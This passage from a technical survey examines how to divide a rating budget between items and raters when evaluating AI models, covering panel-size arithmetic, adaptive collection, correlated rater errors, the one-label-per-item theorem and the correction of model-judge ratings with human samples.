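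*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of how far ratings split into opposed camps, concludes that 20 raters per item are sufficient because the estimates improve only slowly after that. This is a good reason not to pay for more raters, but an estimate from 20 is still imprecise, with a margin of error of about 22 points on a share near one half. Twenty raters are enough to distinguish an item that divides people evenly from one that hardly divides them, but not a 60/40 split from a 50/50 one.

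Comparing two groups takes the most raters, because both groups' estimates contain sampling error. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another would call a reply unsafe. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number needed in each group is

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.45 \times 0.55 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.10^2} \approx 390.$$

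The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The calculation assumes a random sample from each group and a single item chosen in advance. If the developer tests 100 items and no real differences exist, about five will still show a statistically significant difference. The simplest correction divides the false-alarm rate by 100, which raises the requirement to about 925 people per group.

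The third round of DICES included 23 Black and 25 White raters. With groups this small, the difference between them on a single conversation has to reach about 40 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Most gaps of 10 or 15 points would have been missed.

Small panels can also make comparisons between models unreliable, even though these comparisons draw on many items. Korn and Welty report that researchers often need more than ten raters per item to capture disagreement. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten are too few for many common measures, though the number needed also depends on how a developer divides the budget between items and raters.

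### Collecting more ratings only where raters disagree

A developer can vary the number of raters per item. One method is to plan for five and stop as soon as three agree, since the remaining votes can't change the majority label. This takes an average of 3.3 raters on an item that splits raters 90/10, a third fewer than five, and 4.1 on a 60/40 item.

Rules that stop before the outcome is certain save more ratings. Suppose a developer has 1,000 items, of which 800 split 90/10 and 200 split 60/40. Eleven raters for every item would require 11,000 ratings. If the developer instead collects three ratings on each item and adds eight more only when the first three disagree, the total falls to about 5,900, or 47% fewer. The majority labels are nearly as accurate, matching the population's view on the 60/40 items 74.4% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the full panel.

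The recorded minority shares are too low on average because the stopping rule depends on the votes. If three raters happen to agree, their agreement becomes the final record, but if they disagree, later votes dilute the disagreement. In this example, the average recorded minority share is 4.8% on the 90/10 items, less than half the true share, and 36.5% on the 60/40 items. A developer who used these records to measure disagreement would underestimate it.

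The developer can correct this with few extra ratings by recording the order of the votes. Every item has a first three votes, so those votes give an unbiased estimate of the average minority share across the dataset. To estimate how often raters disagree on an item after three unanimous votes, the developer can send a random tenth of the unanimous items to the full panel. In the example, that adds about 500 ratings and leaves a saving of 42%.

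Sheng and colleagues tested adaptive collection on 12 datasets whose correct labels they knew, using simulated raters who were right 60% of the time. Every item began with three labels. Models trained on the collected labels averaged 73.7% accuracy when the researchers spread extra labels evenly, and 76.4% when they gave the extra labels to the items whose majority was least certain. Accuracy rose to 79.5% when they also considered a trained model's uncertainty about each item.

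The measure of certainty made a large difference. Choosing the items with the most mixed votes worked worse, in the long run, than spreading labels evenly. With raters who are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves no real doubt about the correct label, but choosing by mixed votes would keep adding labels to that item. It would also never add labels to an item on which the first three raters were all wrong. The better rule calculates the probability that the current majority is mistaken, assuming before any votes that every split is equally likely. This probability is 31% after a 2–1 vote, 6% after a 3–0 vote, and practically zero after 600–400. An item with a 3–0 vote therefore has lower priority than one with a 2–1 vote, but it can still receive more labels.

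These gains come from artificial raters who made independent mistakes about questions with one correct answer. On questions of value, adaptive collection is still a sensible way to find the majority view, but the extra votes on a split item may only show that people disagree.

### When raters make the same errors

All the panel sizes above assume independent raters, but people from the same recruitment site or with the same training may share errors. Let $r$ be the correlation between two raters' errors, where an error is the distance between a rating and the target. If each rating has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the average of K ratings has a variance of

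$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left(1 + (K-1)r\right).$$

An average of independent ratings would have a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size, the number of independent raters who would be equally informative:

$$K_{\text{effective}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)r}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1, five raters give as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and 41 raters give only as much as 8.2. The effective size never exceeds $1/r$, which is ten here, however many people the developer adds. Estimating an evenly split share to within 10 points takes an effective size of 96, so no panel with this correlation could do it. Even with a correlation of 0.01, it would take about 2,400 people.

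The formula resembles Spearman–Brown, but a high correlation is bad here because $r$ measures errors that raters share, not real differences between items. One panel's votes aren't enough to separate shared errors from real differences, so estimating $r$ requires questions with known answers or several panels from different sources.

Recruiting from different sources also helps. Ten raters from one site, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, have an effective size of 5.3. Five from each of two sites, with the same correlation within each site and none between them, have an effective size of 7.1 for the same money. This works only if the sites' errors are unrelated, so it would not remove a bias that people everywhere share, such as a preference for longer answers.

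A related problem arises when the same people judge many items, because each person's habits recur in every item they rate. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated comparisons between models, both with and without these rater habits. For one measure of error, including the habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments.

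The panel sizes in the table are for independent raters, so a developer who expects raters to share errors should compare those sizes with the panel's effective size, not the number of people on it.

| Purpose | Raters on one item | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Find a correct label, 97% of the time | 3 | Each rater is right 90% of the time |
| Find a correct label, 90% of the time | 9 | Each rater is right 70% of the time |
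| Find the majority view, at least 90% of the time | 5 | The population splits 80/20 |
| Find the majority view, 90% of the time | 41 | The population splits 60/40 |
| Obtain an average score with a reliability of 0.8 | 9 to 13 | Answers vary as much as in Broukhim and colleagues' study |
| Show that fewer than 10% of people dissent | 29 | All 29 agree |
| Estimate a share to within 10 points | 96 | The share is near one half, with 95% confidence |
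| Estimate a share to within 5 points | 384 | The share is near one half, with 95% confidence |
| Detect a 10-point difference between two groups | 390 in each | Shares near one half, 80% power, one item chosen in advance |

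## Dividing a fixed budget between more items and more raters

The panel sizes above are for a single item, but developers usually compare models on many items to find out which is better overall. With a budget of 3,000 ratings, a developer could collect one rating on each of 3,000 items, three on each of 1,000, or 100 on each of 30. A theorem supports rating 3,000 items once each, while several simulations of safety and toxicity tests support using large panels on few items.

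### The argument for one label per item

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to compare two binary classifiers, which sort items into two classes such as safe and unsafe. A reward model that picks the better answer in a preference pair is also a binary classifier. In their setup, a developer collects an odd number of labels on each item, takes the majority, and chooses the classifier that agrees with more of these majority labels. They proved that, for a large enough budget, the developer is most likely to choose the better classifier by collecting one label per item.

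Only the items on which the classifiers disagree affect the choice. Score such an item +1 if its label matches the better classifier's answer and −1 if it matches the worse one's, and score all other items 0. If each label is right with probability $q$ and the better classifier's accuracy is higher by $\epsilon$, the expected score per item is

$$(2q - 1)\,\epsilon.$$

Label errors shrink the measured gap between the classifiers but don't reverse it. If each label is right 80% of the time, the expected measured gap is 0.6 times the true gap. The majority of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected measured gap to 0.792 times the true gap, or 1.32 times the gap measured with single labels.

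Buying three votes per item also cuts the number of items to a third. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of items, so having three times as many items reduces it by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is more than the factor of 1.32 gained from three votes. Less accurate labels don't change this result, because the gain from three votes never exceeds 1.5.

Suppose two classifiers are right 85% and 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the budget is 900 labels. With one label on each of 900 items, the better classifier scores higher about 95% of the time. With three labels on each of 300 items, it scores higher about 90% of the time.

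Comparing the two factors is only a rule of thumb. The proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare event shrinks as a sample grows. If an item scores +1 with probability $x$, −1 with probability $y$ and 0 with probability $z$, the chance that the better classifier fails to win on N items shrinks roughly like

$$\left(2\sqrt{xy} + z\right)^N.$$

In the example, each set of three labels multiplies this quantity by 0.9953 if the labels go to three different items, and by 0.9973 if they all go to one item. The difference builds up over hundreds of items.

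The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes. Under their assumptions, one label per item was always at least as good as three or eleven, apart from tiny differences they attribute to numerical rounding error.

They leave open whether a developer could do better by collecting a third label only when the first two disagree. At 80% accuracy, this produces the same majority labels with an average of 2.32 labels per item instead of three. By the rule of thumb, that is still too expensive, because √2.32 ≈ 1.52 is more than 1.32.

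### Assumptions and exceptions

The theorem defines the correct label as the one that most raters in the population would choose. It assumes that raters err independently and that, on every item, a randomly chosen rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Dorner and Hardt name several situations where a developer may need more than one label per item.

One case is when the developer wants to know how accurate a classifier is, not only which of two is better. In the example above, one label per item would give measured accuracies of 71% and 68% for classifiers that are right 85% and 80% of the time. The order is correct, but both figures are far too low. Majority labels from three raters would raise them only to 78% and 74%. A developer who compares a model with a fixed pass mark therefore needs more accurate labels or a correction for label errors.

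Another exception is when new items are expensive. By the same rule of thumb, if labels are 80% accurate, three votes per item are better than one when preparing an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. With 90% accurate labels, the threshold is about 4.1 times. A prompt taken from existing chat logs may cost almost nothing, but a conversation in which a specialist spends half an hour trying to provoke a model costs far more than a few ratings.

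The remaining exceptions involve labels that favour the worse classifier. Raters and a poor reward model may both prefer long answers, for example. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 10% of items and the worse one alone on 6%, so the true gap is 4 percentage points. If labels are right 60% of the time on the former items and 75% of the time on the latter, the expected score with one label per item is

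$$0.10 \times 0.2 - 0.06 \times 0.5 = -0.01.$$

The worse classifier now leads by one point on average, and adding items only makes the wrong result more certain. Each item would need 17 votes for the better classifier to lead on average. A similar problem can arise if the worse classifier's developer trained it on part of the test set, because it may have learned the mistakes in the labels.

Majority votes can also have an advantage if rater accuracy varies much more among the items that the worse classifier gets right than among those the better classifier gets right. Voting improves labels less when accuracy varies, so it would mainly improve the labels that help the better classifier. Even in these exceptions, one label per item can still be the better choice. It was better in two thirds of the settings Dorner and Hardt tried in which labels were less accurate on the items that only the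 better classifier got right.

They also recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample before the main test. This helps a developer catch unclear instructions and unsuitable raters early.

### Simulations that favour larger panels

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a different conclusion by treating disagreement between raters as something a model should reproduce. Few datasets have enough ratings to try out many designs, so they built a simulator. Each run has five steps:

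1. The simulator draws a label distribution for each item, using a formula fitted to a real dataset. One item might be 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe".
2. It draws K human ratings from that distribution.
3. It draws K responses for model A from the same distribution, so model A behaves exactly like the human panel.
4. It mixes the distribution with random noise and draws K responses for model B. With 30% noise that happens to be 20% "safe", model B answers "safe" 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55% of the time.
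5. It scores both models against the human ratings and records model A's lead.

The researchers repeated this 1,000 times. They then reran the simulation, drawing each response at random from either model's distribution, so that the models no longer differed. The p-value is the share of these no-difference runs in which model A's lead exceeds its lead in the original runs. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant. Model A was set up to be better in the original runs, so a good design should produce a low p-value.

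Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1 to 500. The table shows the smallest budget that reached significance with 30% noise, and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Accuracy compares a model's most common response with the most common human rating. Total variation measures how far the model's share of each label is from the panel's.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
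|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500 ratings, K = 1 | 1,000 ratings, K = 120 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 ratings, K = 1 | 500 ratings, K = 80 |
| D3 | 2 | 2,500 ratings, K = 2 | 1,000 ratings, K = 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 5 | 250 ratings, K = 1 | 250 ratings, K = 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 12 | 500 ratings, K = 100 | 250 ratings, K = 240 |

On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure, and the smallest budgets almost always had more than ten ratings per item. This second finding holds for measures such as total variation, but for accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets.

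The item from step 1 shows why total variation needs more ratings. With one response from the model and one from a human rater, model A disagrees with the rater 42% of the time even though it matches the panel's distribution perfectly, and model B disagrees 48% of the time. With hundreds of responses, model A's share of "safe" answers is almost the same as the panel's, while model B's is about 15 points too low.

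A very large K would hide the same difference when the metric is accuracy. Both models answer "safe" more than half the time, so "safe" would be the most common response from each, and both would count as correct. In one set of simulations using 2,500 ratings of the toxic comments, model A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rating per item, 65% with ten and 41% with 100. Ties probably explain some of the fall, since 100 ratings per item left only 25 items.

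A moderate increase in K didn't improve results for total variation in those simulations either. Model A won 86% of runs with one rating per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. A developer who moves from one rating per item to ten could therefore do worse, even when the aim is to measure the spread of opinion.

The smallest budgets in the table also leave very few items. With 80 ratings per item, a budget of 500 ratings covers six conversations. With 240 per item, a budget of 250 covers a single tweet. This is enough in the simulator because it adds noise to every item in the same way. A real model may fail only on certain topics, and six conversations could easily include none of those topics. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of noise or check their results on newly collected data.

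The best K also depends on the statistic being reported. For total variation on DICES with 500 ratings, 80 ratings per item gave the lowest p-value, but seven gave the narrowest 95% confidence interval for model A's lead.

Homan and colleagues, who found five to ten ratings per item too few for many measures, used a similar simulator for numerical scores. It draws an average score and a spread for each item, then shifts model B's averages up or down at random. One of their measures was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's average score and the panel's. They report that even with 1,000 items, this measure needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance.

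At one noise level, 100 ratings per item gave the lowest p-values on six of the seven datasets. With mean absolute error as the metric, the total number of ratings needed ranged from 2,000 for toxic comments to 100,000 for tweets about Brexit, so a budget that works for one dataset can be far too small for another.

### Tracking raters across items

Both simulators treat every rating as coming from a different person, so they leave out the habits a real rater repeats across items.

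*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026) measured the effect of ignoring this by drawing repeatedly from actual ratings instead of using fitted formulas. The researchers tried two methods on DICES, in which every rater judged every conversation. The tracked method drew one group of raters and used their ratings for all the items, while the untracked method drew raters separately for each item. The researchers drew model A's responses in the same way as the human ratings and altered a share of model B's at random.

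With 5,000 ratings, 40 per item and 30% noise, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the analysis tracked individual raters and 0.019 when it did not. Both values are below 0.05, but ignoring rater habits made the evidence look considerably stronger than it was.

The difference mattered more when the models were closer together. With 20% noise, the untracked comparison of accuracy reached significance at 25,000 ratings, while the tracked one did not at any budget up to 50,000. The tracked panels had at most 100 people, and adding items doesn't average out those people's shared habits, as the error formula for crossed designs also implies.

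The toxic comments came in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough for accuracy. Keeping the batches together raised the requirement to 2,500. The true increase may be smaller than fivefold, because the researchers tested no budgets between 1,000 and 2,500. One rating per item was best in both cases.

The toxicity results are weaker evidence about large panels. Each comment had only five original ratings, so a simulated panel of 20 had to repeat some of them several times. Such a panel can't reproduce the variety of views among 20 different people.

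### Why the theorem and the simulations disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what is being measured. Under the theorem, the majority answer is correct, so an item with a 70–30 split and one with a 95–5 split have the same correct label. Total variation measures how closely the ratings reproduce the split itself, which a single rating cannot reveal. Korn and Welty therefore recommend more items for measuring agreement with the majority, and more raters for measuring the range of opinion.

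The theorem also assumes that each classifier gives one fixed answer to each item, whereas in the simulations each model responds K times and its accuracy depends on its most common response. Raising K in the simulations therefore changes the models' answers as well as the labels. The theorem is closer to an ordinary benchmark that records one answer per prompt, while the simulations are closer to a test of whether a model can reproduce the variety of human opinion.

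The theorem covers only two possible labels, and the best K can change when there are more. Pandita and colleagues also ran simulations with invented label distributions in which one label was more common than the rest. For accuracy, the best K was 1 with two labels, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. One rating per item may therefore not be best for a six-point preference scale.

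These differences don't fully explain the results for accuracy on DICES. Pandita and colleagues found that 1,000 ratings were enough, with one per item. The 2026 follow-up needed 5,000, with 40 per item, even without tracking raters. For D3, the requirement also rose, from 2,500 ratings with two per item to 10,000 with 100 per item. D3 has only two labels, so the number of labels can't be the reason there.

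This may be because noise reverses the majority on some items but not others. On the 70–30 item above, model B still answers "safe" 55% of the time. The expected gap in accuracy grows from 6 percentage points with one rating and one response per model to about 25 points with 41 ratings and 41 responses per model. This fourfold increase is smaller than the factor of √41 ≈ 6.4 that the developer would gain by spreading the ratings over more items.

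If an item splits raters 60–40 and noise lowers model B's share of "safe" answers from 60% to 45%, the expected gap grows from 3 points to about 52, a factor of 17. Larger panels would then be worth having fewer items. If noise reversed more majorities in the follow-up's simulations than in the earlier ones, the best K would rise. This explanation is untested, and checking it would require counting the reversed majorities in both sets of simulations.

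The theorem is the better guide for a developer who compares models' fixed answers to yes-or-no safety questions, because the conflicting results come from models that answer each item many times. The developer should still divide the work among many people. Dorner and Hardt assume a new, randomly chosen rater for each item. In the tracked DICES simulation, K was also the total number of raters, so K = 1 meant that one person labelled everything.

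### One label or several for training data

The same choice arises when ratings are used to train a model. A model can average out some mistakes by learning from many similar items, which favours more items. But if labels are very inaccurate, or the model is prone to learning individual mistakes, more raters per item may help more.

Early evidence was mixed. According to Dorner and Hardt's review of earlier research, Sheng and colleagues found that repeated labels could beat additional items for some decision-tree models when labels were very noisy. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that labeling many items once is better when rater quality is above a threshold. They also cite research in which the best choice depended on the cost of new items and on how complex a pattern the model could learn.

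Poor raters are harder to identify when each item has only one label. The Dawid–Skene model relies on comparing raters on the same items, so with no overlap it estimates that every rater is perfect. Khetan and colleagues replace the missing comparisons with a model's predictions. They first train the model on the raw labels, then estimate each rater's confusion matrix by treating the model's predictions as correct. They use these matrices to estimate the probability that each possible label is correct, and retrain the model using those probabilities.

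This method works if each rater labels enough items and the first model is reasonably accurate. In experiments with images, Khetan and colleagues found that one label per image was the best use of a fixed budget when new images cost almost nothing. For questions of value, the method, like the Dawid–Skene model, can misclassify a consistent minority view as poor work.

Labelling more items also worked better in experiments on text. With a budget of 12,000 labels, *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared labelling 12,000 examples once each with labelling 4,000 examples three times each and taking a majority vote. Single labels gave better results every time, across four language tasks and three models of very different sizes. For detecting offensive language, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with three.

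As a compromise, they also labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples that were hardest for the model to fit. This raised the average score only from 81.5 to 81.6 for offensive language, and from 58.7 to 59.1 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These gains may not justify the extra work, and on questions of value, the examples that are hardest to fit may be hard because people disagree about them.

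Training a model to predict the label distribution requires more ratings per item. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used items with 100 ratings each, again about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli trained models on the share of ratings each label received in random subsets and compared them with a model trained only on majority labels. The table shows how much of the 100-rating improvement over the majority-label model remained with fewer ratings per item.

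| Ratings per item | Matching the label distribution | Identifying which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Even three ratings per item produced a better match to the label distribution than majority labels based on all 100 ratings, because label shares preserve some of the disagreement. Identifying contested items took more ratings because it depends on estimating the size of the minority on each item. Kohli found a similar pattern in the larger DICES collection, where three ratings per item kept 90% of the improvement in matching the distribution and 62% of the improvement in identifying contested items.

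Kohli used the same items throughout, so the results don't show whether new items would have helped more than extra ratings. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested that choice on datasets labelled for emotion. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across more items produced better predictions than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. The second extra vote on an item improved predictions by only about a third as much as the first.

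More items help only if their labels are good enough to learn from. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to the initial training data barely improved its reward model. Performance rose steadily when the added pairs were curated. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on just 290,000 of the curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Developers with many doubtful pairs may therefore gain more from checking them than from collecting others. But the experiment compared curated with uncurated data, so it doesn't show that buying several ratings per pair would have been a good way to check them.

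## When model ratings can replace some human ratings

A language model can rate an item for a tiny fraction of what a person charges, so a developer with a fixed budget has good reason to use one. The model might replace a panel member. It might predict which items people will disagree on, so that the developer can assign more raters to them. Or it might rate every item while people rate only a sample, which the developer then uses to correct the model's average. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines treat the model's output as ground truth or apply informal fixes, such as combining its answers to several prompts.

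### Testing whether a model can take a rater's place

A model's agreement with the majority label doesn't settle whether it can replace a person, because people also disagree with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the model with each member of a human panel. Their test has five steps:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
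2. The developer leaves out one person. For each item, the developer finds the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
3. The developer counts the items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and the items on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. The developer subtracts an allowance from the person's result, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The model beats the person if its result is significantly higher than the reduced one.
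5. The developer repeats this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the panel.

Suppose that, over 100 items, the model does better than one person on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model does at least as well as the person on 80% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 85%. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the person's figure to 65%, and the model clearly beats it (p < 0.01). An allowance of 0.1 lowers it only to 75%, and the model's lead could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The same model would therefore pass against an expert, where the allowance is 0.2, but not against a crowd worker, where it is 0.1. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. Because the allowance can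 decide the result, a developer should fix it before seeing any results.

Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which raters compared two models' conversations. This failure may partly reflect too little data, because most of the comparisons had only two expert ratings, so leaving out one expert left only one person to compare with.

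The test can also be too easy. In a dataset of summaries, raters gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The model Mistral-v3 passed on consistency because it gave the top score about as often, even though its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the raters' scores. The test has the same weakness on safety data in which 97% of conversations are safe, because a model that never flags anything will tie with people on almost every item. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

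Most preference datasets can't meet the requirement that the same people label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement (1 − alpha) of more than 10%.

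They applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 20 datasets. With the default prompting method, models passed in 35% of the 201 pairings of model and dataset. Counting each model's best result from up to five prompting methods raised this to 47%, but that figure is inflated because each model had several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets with at least one method. No model passed on the datasets about persuasion, loneliness or hate speech.

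On MultiPref, the preference data that Huang and colleagues used for training, alpha among the human raters was 0.28. Replacing one human label with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while using one from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. Omar and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the dataset than on the model, so a developer has to run the test on each new task.

Passing seems to be good evidence of accuracy when items have a correct label. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on one dataset of images with known labels. Eight of them passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

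### What passing means when people disagree about values

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the panel's majority label gets a perfect score, but on questions of value, such a model would be a poor substitute for the panel. In the earlier panel of ten, the same seven people opposed the same three on every disputed conversation. Suppose a model always sides with the seven. When the developer leaves out one of the three, the model agrees with seven of the nine remaining people, while the person left out agrees with only two. When the developer leaves out one of the seven, that person and the model tie. The model passes easily, but if it replaced the whole panel, the view of the three would disappear from the data.

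A pass therefore means that one more rating from the model is about as good a guide to the panel's common view as one more rating from a person. Both tests substitute only one rater at a time, so a pass is not evidence that the model can replace several people at once.

Omar and colleagues show the difference on conversations from DICES. With their best prompts, four models passed against all the raters together, but only one of them, Gemma-3-12B, also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters. The earlier analysis of DICES found that these raters agreed with each other more than chance would explain, so a label from outside the group might well lower their agreement. But a failure can also mean that there were too few data to rule out a loss. Human alpha on this dataset was 0.20, the lowest value at which Omar and colleagues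 recommend using the test. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1.

They also propose a stricter version that fails a model for raising agreement too much, since a panel that looks more united than the population is also misleading. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to minority raters, or to items that a single person flags. This could protect a minority view, but the developer would have to decide which minorities should get the extra weight.

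### Predicting where people will disagree

A model that can't replace human raters may still help a developer decide how many to hire for each item. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer in their study ten times, then measured the gap between its average scores for the two answers to each prompt. People agreed more on prompts with larger gaps. The rank correlation was modest, at 0.38 for text and 0.23 for audio, but the pattern also appeared with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash. A single rater favoured the same answer as the full panel 76 to 78% of the time on prompts with the widest gaps, but only 49 to 52% of the time, roughly chance, on those with the narrowest.

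Broukhim and colleagues suggest hiring two raters for a text prompt when the gap exceeds 23 points, and three otherwise. They estimate that this reduces the number of ratings by about 33%, but that figure applies only to the prompts that get two raters. If half the prompts qualify, the total reduction is about 17%. Three raters are far too few for the remaining prompts, where a single rating barely helps predict the panel's choice, so a developer might do better to use the saved ratings there.

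A narrow gap can mean that the two answers are equally good or that people have strong and opposite preferences, so it doesn't explain why people disagree. People may also disagree about a pair when the model rates one answer far above the other. A developer can find such cases by sending a random sample of the wide-gap prompts to a full panel.

Another approach is to train a model to predict the split itself, as Li and colleagues did with two small models in *Judging with Confidence*. The table shows the average squared difference between the predicted and actual vote shares.

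| Method | Votes used | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for a probability after written reasoning | None | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Rescaling the model's confidence by a single number | A calibration set | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Training on vote shares | 5,000 pairs, ten votes each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Training with a squared penalty on single votes | 50,000 pairs, one vote each | 0.076 | 0.089 |

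Both kinds of training used 50,000 votes, but the one that spread them over ten times as many pairs gave better predictions. This is consistent with the case for adding items rather than raters per item, although the training methods also differed. Rescaling takes far fewer resources than training and came second for Gemma, so it is worth trying first.

The votes came from a language model playing personas. Li and colleagues also tested their models on about 1,000 pairs that three people had judged. The best Gemma model in the table matched the majority on 73% of these pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But a model can match the majority without predicting how people split, so it remains unclear how well these models would predict the spread of human opinion.

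### Ten ratings from one model are not ten raters

A developer can easily collect many ratings from one model, but they may add much less information than the same number of independent ratings. Li and colleagues asked an untrained Gemma model for repeated answers and used the share that favoured each response as its prediction. The squared error was 0.125 with ten answers and 0.122 with thirty. If the error has a fixed part and a part inversely proportional to the number of answers, unlimited answers would still leave an error of about 0.120. By the earlier formula for effective panel size, those unlimited answers would be worth fewer than two independent ratings.

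The averages in Broukhim and colleagues' study contain a similar fixed error. Each PRISM answer already had a score from the person who held the original conversation. The average of GPT-4o's ten ratings was 10 points above that score for text and 18 points above it for audio. The human raters' average was within half a point of it for text and 7 points above it for audio. Collecting more ratings from GPT-4o would measure its upward bias more precisely but would not remove it. That bias cancels out when the same model compares two answers, but a bias toward long answers does not.

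Varying the prompt helps a little. When Omar and colleagues took a majority vote over one model's answers to different prompts, the pass rate was 41%, compared with 35–37% for the individual prompting methods they used with every model. Entering one model's repeated ratings into a Dawid–Skene model as separate raters would do harm, because their agreement would count as evidence of accuracy.

A model judge's ratings alone can't show whether it is biased. If it scores long answers higher, long answers may be better, or the judge may be biased toward length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recommends checking a few trusted labels for each combination of judge, task and suspected bias. An evaluator who controls how answers are presented can also compare paired versions of the same answer.

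### Correcting a model's average with human ratings

A developer who only needs an average can remove the bias without knowing its cause. The model rates all N items, and people rate a random sample of n of them. If $m$ is the model's rating of an item and $h$ is the human rating, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - m_j).$$

This estimate is the model's average rating across all items, plus the average difference (human minus model) on the items that both rated. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, after the title of a 2023 *Science* paper by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, which *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) cites.

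Suppose a model flags 12% of 10,000 conversations as unsafe. People judge 400 of them and flag 36 (9%), while the model flags 52 of the same 400 (13%). The human rate is 4 percentage points lower than the model's, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 12 − 4 = 8%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the people disagree. If the model flagged 20 conversations that people considered safe and missed 4 that people flagged, the standard error is 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the 400 human ratings alone. The developer would have needed about 560 human ratings to do as well without the model. With more disagreement, the correction could be less precise than the human ratings alone. A weighted version prevents this:

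$$\text{human average} + w \times (\text{model's average on all items} - \text{model's average on the shared items}).$$

A weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 8.4%. With that weight, the 400 human ratings give about as much precision as 800 would without the model ratings.

The correction adjusts the average rating to match what the human raters would have given, so it keeps any bias they have. It also doesn't change the model's individual labels, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to train on them.

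### How many human labels a model can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This condition often holds for newly released models, which may be better than any available judge. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

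An invented example illustrates the limit. Suppose a model and a judge each answer 95% of questions correctly and never make a mistake on the same question. The judge then rejects 10% of the model's answers, but half of these are correct. Even with unlimited ratings from the judge, the best weighting of its ratings saves only 47% of the human labels. If the judge made exactly the same mistakes as the model, it would approve every answer and save no labels. If it were right 99% of the time, with no shared mistakes, it could save 82%.

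By the same arithmetic, judges become less useful as models become safer. If 3% of replies are unsafe, a judge that matches the panel on 95% of replies mislabels 5%, which is more than the share that are unsafe. Even if the judge caught every unsafe reply, it could reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 36%.

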